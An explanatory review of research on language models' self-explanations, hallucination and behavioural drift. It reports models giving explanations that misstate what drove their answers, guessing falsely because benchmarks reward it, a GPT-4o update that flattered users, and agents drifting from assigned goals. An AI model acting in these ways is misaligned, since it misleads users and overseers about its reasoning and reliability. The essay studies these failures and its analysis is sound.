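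Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models predict their own behaviour. For example, a model would classify a film review as positive or negative, then edit it as little as possible to change its own verdict. The researchers gave the edited review back to the model to see whether its verdict changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change almost any reader's verdict, so success may depend more on understanding film reviews than on self-knowledge.

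In a variation of the same experiment, the researchers asked the models to identify the main reasons for a verdict before editing the review. The edits then agreed better with the passages that human annotators considered important, but they tended to be worse at changing the model's verdict. The extra step made the explanations look more sensible but describe the model less accurately.

### Measuring faithfulness and training for it

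Developers who want to improve faithfulness need a way to measure it, but there is no agreed measure. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all existing measures as proxies, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare them with.

Many measures of whether a chain of thought is faithful work by altering it. One removes a step and checks whether the answer changes, on the theory that it should if the step contributed to the answer. Angdembay and Aryal (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared such measures with human annotators' judgements. When the model's answer was correct, the measures scored 0.63 to 0.67 at separating faithful from unfaithful reasoning, where guessing would score 0.5. When the answer was wrong, none was detectably better than guessing,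 and most of the unfaithful reasoning was in those cases. An LLM judge did better, scoring 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

Removing steps tended to give the opposite result to the annotators' judgments. One possible reason is that a model can often work out a missing step again, so its answer stays the same even without a step it had really used.

But the annotators may be wrong too, because they see only the text. Sometimes the text is enough to show that the stated reasoning didn't produce the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The model writes that 2 × 3 = 6 and that 2 + 3 = 23, and then concludes "6 > 5, so yes." The conclusion is right, but it plainly didn't come from the line above it. Most unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect from the text.

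Planted hints provide more reliable labels for whether a chain of thought is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used 1,016 chains of thought from models that had followed a misleading hint. Some acknowledged the hint, but most did not. A common measure, which cuts the chain of thought short to see whether the answer changes, scored 52% to 54% at distinguishing those that acknowledged the hint from those that did not, little better than guessing. The researchers' own method, a classifier trained on a network's internal activity, scored 85% to 88%.

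The researchers gave finished texts, written by ten different models, to two small models and recorded the activity in the small models as they processed the texts. The method may therefore detect something about how unfaithful reasoning reads, which could be useful, without measuring what happened when a model produced it, so it is not quite a check of explanations against the computation behind them.

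Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train models directly to give faithful explanations, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then add a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late. If the model's answer changes to Jordan wanting to take the credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

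The training rewarded the model for mentioning the added word in its explanation when the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out when it hadn't. A model could not do well by mentioning every added word, since many of them made no difference, or by mentioning none.

Before the training, I and M were almost uncorrelated in two fairly small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Afterwards, the correlation rose as high as 0.66 on the types of question used in training and 0.69 on a new type. But learning to report the influence of random words made Llama only slightly better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion, and it didn't help Qwen. Training on opinions didn't help either model with random words.

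In another version, Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this but still failed to mention the influential words when explaining their answers. So a model can learn to detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanation. This challenges Sarkar's view that the relevant information was unavailable, as well as the hope that self-knowledge will automatically produce honest explanations.

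This kind of training can reward a model for mentioning "secretly", but not for disclosing an influence that nobody has thought to test. Mentioning the word also doesn't explain how it affected the answer. *Faithful Serum* (2026) improves explanations without retraining the model. It uses a separate method to identify which parts of the input influenced the answer, then steers the model's attention towards those parts while the model writes its explanation. Much of the improvement comes from the separate method, because the explanations partly restate its findings.

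### People misreport their reasons too

People would not do perfectly on these tests. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

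In later experiments on "choice blindness", people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often infer their own reasons from common beliefs about cause and effect, much as an onlooker would. Mayne and colleagues tested a similar idea in models by swapping explanations. They found that a model's own account is mostly what a well-informed outsider would say, with a little extra, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected of people.

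People often can't accurately report the mental processes behind their decisions, so critics who say an explanation requires such a report must apply that standard to people too. But when a lot depends on a person's reasons, institutions don't just take the person's word for them. If an employer says that age played no part in a rejection, an investigator compares how the employer treated younger applicants with similar records. This kind of check is easier with a model, because the investigator can change the applicant's age and run the model again, whereas an employer will remember the first application.

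When people explain a decision, they also give others something to hold them to. If an official tells a tenant that burst pipes take priority over dripping taps, and a burst pipe comes last the following week, the tenant can quote the rule back, and the official may be embarrassed or overruled. GPT-5.2 stated a principle of not taking active measures but did not keep to it in the next version of the same question. A model's stating such a principle doesn't make it binding, but an organisation can adopt it as a rule for its own decisions.

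### Explaining the subject

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that the complaint that LLMs can't explain themselves rests on a misunderstanding of what people want from an explanation. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. They don't want a list of the network's activations, just as they wouldn't expect a friend to describe neurons. A model can give such reasons, and they are correct if they fit the facts about the subject.

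This follows from Choi's definition of knowledge. A system knows a subject if a mechanism of fixed size can produce correct answers to an unlimited range of questions about it. The ordinary rules of multiplication meet this condition, but a table of products doesn't, because it has to grow with every new pair of numbers. Justifications are outputs too, so an examiner can judge them in the same way as answers. A system that can also justify its answers knows a larger subject.

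Choi is right about questions such as why a patient's dose is so low, since a pharmacist can check the model's reasons without examining the network's internals. The model's account of the subject still has to be correct, and a successful answer doesn't guarantee that it is. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had LLMs adjust the settings of a compiler, a program that translates source code into computer instructions. Their choices worked more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. When they tuned a machine-learning system instead, their explanations were correct more often than their choices worked, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

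Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strict for this use. If the model points out a swollen joint and a high uric acid level, the doctor can examine the joint and look up the test result, regardless of how the model came to mention them.

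The question "Why did you reject my application?" is different because it is about a decision as well as a subject. A model might reply that the applicant has too little experience, which might be both true and a good reason to reject someone. That reply would meet Choi's standard even if the model had rejected her because of her age. A legal right to an explanation would do little for her if such a reply satisfied it. She needs evidence of how the model treats the same application with a different age.

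## What hallucination is and whether it can be removed

A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination". Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of its own arithmetic, for example, when it wrote that it had carried the one. LLMs also state falsehoods about other subjects, and some lawyers have cited cases in court that LLMs invented.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season.

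### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

A person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there. DeepSeek-V3 computed the wrong dates for a birthday in the same way as it computes right ones, without misperceiving anything. The word "hallucination" may also suggest the wrong remedy, because the obvious way to fix faulty perception is to provide better input.

The journalist Benj Edwards prefers "confabulation", which psychologists use when someone with a damaged memory fills a gap with an invented recollection and believes it. This term fits the birthday example better, because the model filled a gap. It also suggests a different fix: getting the model to detect gaps and leave them empty.

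Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, rejected the words "hallucination" and "confabulation" in 2024. Both words imply that something unusual happens when an answer is false, but they think the process is the same whether the answer is true or false. They call the output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, like a student who hasn't done the reading and writes whatever sounds knowledgeable. Hicks and colleagues argue that developers designed LLMs to produce convincing text, so the output is bullshit even when it is correct.

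An obvious objection is that bullshit needs intent. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student wants the teacher to think that he is reporting what he read. An LLM can't attempt this kind of deception if it has no intentions.

Hicks and colleagues reply that some of Frankfurt's own examples involve no such attempt. They therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They are sure that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They think it may also produce the hard kind, because its function is to seem like a person, but they admit that this depends on controversial views about the mind.

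The soft version avoids the objection because it requires only indifference to the truth. A fuel gauge is also indifferent to the truth, but people don't call its readings bullshit, because its makers tried to get them right. The argument therefore depends on what developers train LLMs to do. Much of that training does aim at "convincing text", but developers now also reward correct answers to problems that a program can check. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a network's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. A model may thus have some information about what it doesn't know and still give a date. The student who hasn't done the reading is in a similar position, and he might stop bluffing if the teacher took marks off for it.

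### Wrong about a source or wrong about the world

If a clinical guideline gives a dose of 50 mg and a model's summary of it says 75 mg, the summary contradicts its source, even if newer research supports 75 mg. If the model reports 50 mg from an outdated guideline, the summary is accurate but the advice is wrong. A reader can catch the first mistake by comparing the summary with the guideline, but catching the second requires evidence beyond these two texts.

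Researchers often call a statement that contradicts the prompt an "intrinsic" hallucination, and one that contradicts the training data or the world "extrinsic". Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind by asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) divides false statements about the world into contradictions of known facts, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, and fabrications, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the tigers of Paris. An encyclopedia article on the telephone refutes the first claim. Reference works are unlikely to mention Parisian tigers, so a reader who looks them up may find nothing that confirms or refutes the second.

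Some mathematical work uses "hallucination" in another sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala treats a statement as true only if it belongs to a given body of documents. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, so a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper addresses this by dividing plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones.

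### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, before any fine-tuning, would make errors even if its training text contained no mistakes, and real training text contains many. Their proof compares writing valid statements with recognising them.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| standing for how many there are of each. Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test if an examiner counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

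error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that consists of accepted statements and the share of the model's output that does.

The proof considers the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, a well-calibrated model must also draw about a tenth of its output from statements below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, which is small when errors far outnumber valid statements, so the rest of that tenth must be errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the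 test.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the training text, so training tends to remove the difference. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

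A model cannot learn to recognize some facts. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face this problem. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

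The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be about people whose birthday is not in the training text. A well-calibrated base model gives dates for such people about as often as that further text does, but it has to guess them, and nearly every guess is wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

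The exact theorem subtracts small corrections. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the floor is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that gets close to this floor, so the true minimum can't be much higher.

This floor applies only to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns, and they rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in their training data. Some models miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" for a different reason. They receive the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out in its chain of thought and counts correctly. A better model can therefore avoid the counting error, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training data.

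The proof applies to any system that developers fit to the distribution of a body of text, whatever its architecture and whether or not it predicts one token at a time. It supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that hallucination is part of normal operation, but only for base models, whereas people mostly use models that have had further training.

### Why later training leaves them in

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist mainly because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of being right therefore does better on average by guessing.

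Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-three chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One says it doesn't know the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets ten more right and 20 wrong, and scores 80. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher despite its 20 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstention (declining to answer because of low confidence). The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rate "I don't know" below a fair-quality answer that contains hallucinations.

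The remedy they propose is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The guesser in the earlier example would now score 80 − 60 = 20, and the honest model would still score 70.

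Many school and university entrance exams have penalised wrong answers, and so have some specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate honesty test won't change much if every other test rewards guessing. They also want each benchmark to state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer, which depends on the penalty. If the penalty isn't stated, its size affects which models score best, since a heavier penalty favours models that answer less often. If it is stated, the same model can do well under heavy and light penalties by changing how often it answers. An evaluator can then check whether a model's errors fall as the threshold rises.

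Kalai and colleagues argue for this reform but do not report trying it. Their argument depends on leaderboards strongly influencing how developers train models, which is plausible but hard to measure from outside. It also depends on a model being able to estimate its own chance of being right. In Lee's experiment with exam answers, DeepSeek V4 was highly confident but usually wrong. A model like that would exceed a 75% confidence threshold on most questions and keep giving wrong answers until training or the penalties corrected its estimates.

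Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would state some falsehoods. If it answers whenever it is more than 75% sure, one in five of the answers it gives at 80% confidence will be wrong. The threshold could be much higher in a hospital than in a pub quiz, but any threshold below 100% allows some errors. Connecting a model to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better under right-or-wrong grading than declining to answer.

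### What the inevitability proofs prove

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is impossible to eliminate. The best known is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It defines a formal world in which a computable function, f, gives the correct answer to every question, and a model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from f's. It then uses results from learning theory to show that no LLM can learn every computable function, so any LLM used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

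The main idea is a diagonal argument, a standard technique in the theory of computation. If all possible models are in one list and all possible questions are in another, then f, the function that gives the correct answers, can be defined so that its answer to the first question differs from the first model's, its answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong, however its developers trained it.

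The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. It constructs the truth so that the models get it wrong, which shows that no model would be right in every possible world. It does not show how well a model does in the actual world. Nor does it show how often a model errs or whether anyone would ask the questions it gets wrong, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many mistakes, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

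Xu and colleagues also describe a more practical limit, which is that LLMs are likely to hallucinate on tasks that need more computation than they can do in the time they have. For example, nobody expects a model to decrypt a well-encrypted message on demand, and "I don't know" would be a good reply to such a request. But their formal definition counts any answer that differs from f's as a hallucination, so a model that admits ignorance is treated the same as one that invents a decryption.

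Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database, which includes the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the inevitability theorem because the system leaves infinitely many questions unanswered. The floor for base models does not apply because the system's replies don't imitate the distribution of any training text. A model that may abstain can therefore avoid stating falsehoods, but there will always be some questions it can't answer.

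Most people would find that system useless. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. In practice, developers have to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid false ones.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses Xu and colleagues' proof to conclude that LLMs cannot fully correct themselves and that external sources and human intervention are indispensable. Those may be good precautions for a hospital or a court, but the proof is a poor reason for them. It guarantees at least one mistake among infinitely many questions, which does not show how much checking a particular job needs.

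### How often current models guess

Tests can measure how often models answer when they should abstain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to penalise wrong guesses because most benchmarks reward guessing.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, whether it answered wrongly, answered partly or declined. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all responses that are wrong. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, but only 20% of its responses are wrong.

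In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's models guess much less. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), put Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, released two weeks earlier. At medium effort, Carbon's rate is also 4%.

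A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by judging well when to answer or by declining nearly every question. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows far less than the leading ones. Carbon can't have achieved its low rate by declining nearly every question, because it had the best overall result on the test when it came out (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

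A model with a high hallucination rate can likewise make fairly few errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the test, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Those 12 points are out of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%, almost as high as Astra's. A model with 30% right and a hallucination rate of 30% would be wrong on 21% of the questions, nearly twice as often as Claude. The share of wrong answers would matter most to someone choosing a model for general questions, while the hallucination rate matters more to someone asking about obscure subjects, where the model often won't know the answer.

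The rate can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a fall of 38 percentage points between two Gemini versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51%, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Still, changes this large between similar models are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed property of LLMs determines the rate. Developers' choices in later training probably matter a great deal.

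The incentives may be improving as well. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which makes it equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a threshold of 50%. The firm's main leaderboard goes further. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the leaderboard score, and the share of missed questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer makes up another 5%. With those weights, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gains from one more guess only if that guess is at least 77% likely to be right. Two leading models still guess wrong on more than half of the questions they miss, so a modest weight on one leaderboard has not been enough to stop such guessing.

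Other measures give very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and then, within hours, as 2%. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was 51%. Both companies could be right, because a model will hallucinate less on ordinary requests than on questions chosen to be difficult, and dividing by all responses gives a lower rate than dividing by only the misses. A buyer who sees "2%" in an advertisement needs to know which questions the company asked and what it divided by to interpret the figure.

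AA-Omniscience also tests only short factual answers. Artificial Analysis has a separate test for contradictions of a source, which uses legal work and checks each document a model writes against the files the model was given. A document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Why accuracy makes a poor target

Regulators have mostly treated hallucination as a problem of accuracy. Li and colleagues cite guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and several European data protection authorities, and they argue that three major European Union laws on AI, personal data and online platforms focus mainly on accuracy. They find that the United States has a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and sector rules that is more flexible but lacks coherent safeguards against hallucination.

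Li and colleagues think relying too heavily on accuracy can make matters worse, and call this the accuracy paradox. Like Hila, they expect people to check a system less as it improves, so the remaining mistakes can do more damage. This resembles epistemia, except that here the system's real improvement encourages people to stop checking.

Accuracy scores also miss some harms. A pension company's chatbot could mislead a customer by listing five advantages of a product and leaving out the annual fee, even if every sentence would pass a fact check. Li and colleagues also worry about flattery, because training on human ratings can reward a model for reassuring people. Another concern is that millions of users could get the same view on a question that has several defensible answers. No reply would be inaccurate, but public debate might become narrower.

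Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Li and colleagues count flattering, biased and oversimplified statements as hallucinations, so accuracy alone can't get rid of them. They don't oppose making models more accurate, but they also want systems to express uncertainty, evaluations to cover a range of viewpoints, and users to have more power over the systems they use. Some regulators already interpret accuracy broadly. The Swedish data protection authority, for example, includes confidence thresholds and human review among its recommended measures.

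The strongest reason not to rely on an accuracy target, which comes from Kalai and colleagues' point about exams, is that it can favor a chatbot that gives wrong answers over one that declines to answer. Suppose a city requires any chatbot that answers tenants' questions to be right at least 78% of the time. One chatbot answers all 100 questions it receives and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Another gets 75 right and three wrong, and passes the other 22 to a clerk. Only the first meets the target, although it misinforms nearly seven times as many tenants. The city could instead limit the share of wrong answers, but it would then need to limit how many questions a chatbot may pass on, because a chatbot could avoid all wrong answers by sending every tenant to the clerk.

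## How a model's behaviour drifts

Suppose the city tests a chatbot, accepts its error rate and uses it to answer tenants' questions. The test result is useful only if the chatbot keeps behaving as it did in the test, and it may not. "Drift" can mean a change in a model's behaviour between versions, during a conversation or task, or between runs of the same prompt. A model's weights don't change by themselves, so each kind of drift must have another cause, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

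### Updates

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step and say whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, while the June version wrote about four and called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

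Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, which developers don't repeat, whereas regular fine-tuning afterwards can change its behaviour. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers with no small factors, the March version called nearly all of them prime. It often listed the divisors it needed to check but didn't do the divisions.

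The 84% comes from a revised test that included composite numbers, but this may not answer the objection. About two thirds of the composite numbers in the test's range end in an even digit or a 5, and a model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. That doesn't prove GPT-4 was doing this, though one of the errors that Chen and colleagues print is a failure to notice that 4,323 is divisible by 3.

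The result of another of their tests is harder to explain by guessing. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4's accuracy at counting the happy numbers in a short range fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. In March, asking it to write out its steps had raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points, but by June it had mostly stopped writing them. Its accuracy seems to have fallen because the update made it less likely to write out its steps, rather than because it lost an ability.

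That doesn't much help someone whose software depends on the habit. The June version also tended to add ordinary text around the code it wrote, so a program that ran its output directly could fail even if the code was correct. Developers can reduce the risk by using a fixed version of a model, called a snapshot, and rerunning their tests before moving to a new one. In 2023, however, OpenAI kept each snapshot for only a few months, so using one only delayed the change.

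Repeating the tests may not be enough either. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and together the changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

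The update did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery, and the company went ahead, finishing the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

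The trial with users was misleading, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI promised to test for flattery and said that behavioural problems could block a release even when the measurements look good. The new tests should catch the same mistake if it recurs, but the testers' vague unease may still be the best warning of a change that nobody has thought to measure.

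A product can also drift while the model inside it stays the same. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Finally, a new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. That line had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

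A Claude Code user who had stayed on the same version of the model would still have had these problems. To keep behaviour stable, a customer also has to keep the system prompt, the settings and the software around the model unchanged. Anthropic's existing tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company says users' reports made it possible to find them. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

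### Getting lost in a conversation

A model may do worse when a user explains a task gradually, even if every part of the product stays fixed. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting up 600 tasks that models usually received in one message. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time.

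The researchers ran each task ten times with each of 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the task arrived in pieces. Models that received all the pieces together in a list did about 95% as well as with the original, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Performance dropped about as much for reasoning models as for the others.

Laban and colleagues also compared each model's good and bad runs on the same task. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the tasks lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their success on a given run depended much more on chance.

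The models often answered too early and then built on the wrong answer. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but eight melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours, because 60 divided by 20 is 3. When it receives that last fact, it has to abandon its earlier answer, which is still in the text it is working from.

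Restating the instructions helps only partly. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instructions at once and 59.1 when they were split across several messages. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the score to 65.3, and a single summary at the end raised it to 76.6. Putting the same pieces in one opening message gave 90.9, so a user whose conversation has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new chat with all the instructions in the first message than to keep correcting the old one.

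Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the task came in one message, but about 30 points remained when it was split across several. A slight difference in an early reply can lead to a different assumption that later replies all build on.

These models are now old, and the users were simulated, but later work finds similar losses. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports drops of up to about 30% when users change what they want during a conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that giving models access to documents does not remove the problem. However, at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, and merging the conversation into one request closed the gap for some methods of finding documents.

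### Long tasks

Mistakes can build up over a long task even if the model is no more likely to make one at the end than at the start. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields. Each edit came with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model would split an organisation's accounts into files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference counted as damage.

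After ten such pairs of edits, the three best models had lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Long conversations could not be the cause, because each edit was a separate session that started from the already damaged document. Letting models use basic tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse. The exception to these losses was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models edited twenty times with almost no damage.

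Short tests would have been a poor guide to these results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. Anyone who delegates this sort of work can keep the original and compare each new version with it. This is quick if a program can check that no entry has disappeared from the accounts, but much slower if someone has to reread a contract.

Programmers can rerun their tests after each change, and they have good reason to. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of requests. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it.

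An agent may also stop pursuing the goal it was given. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund, then sent them news and messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted towards cutting emissions, but the newer models kept to their goal for all 30 steps.

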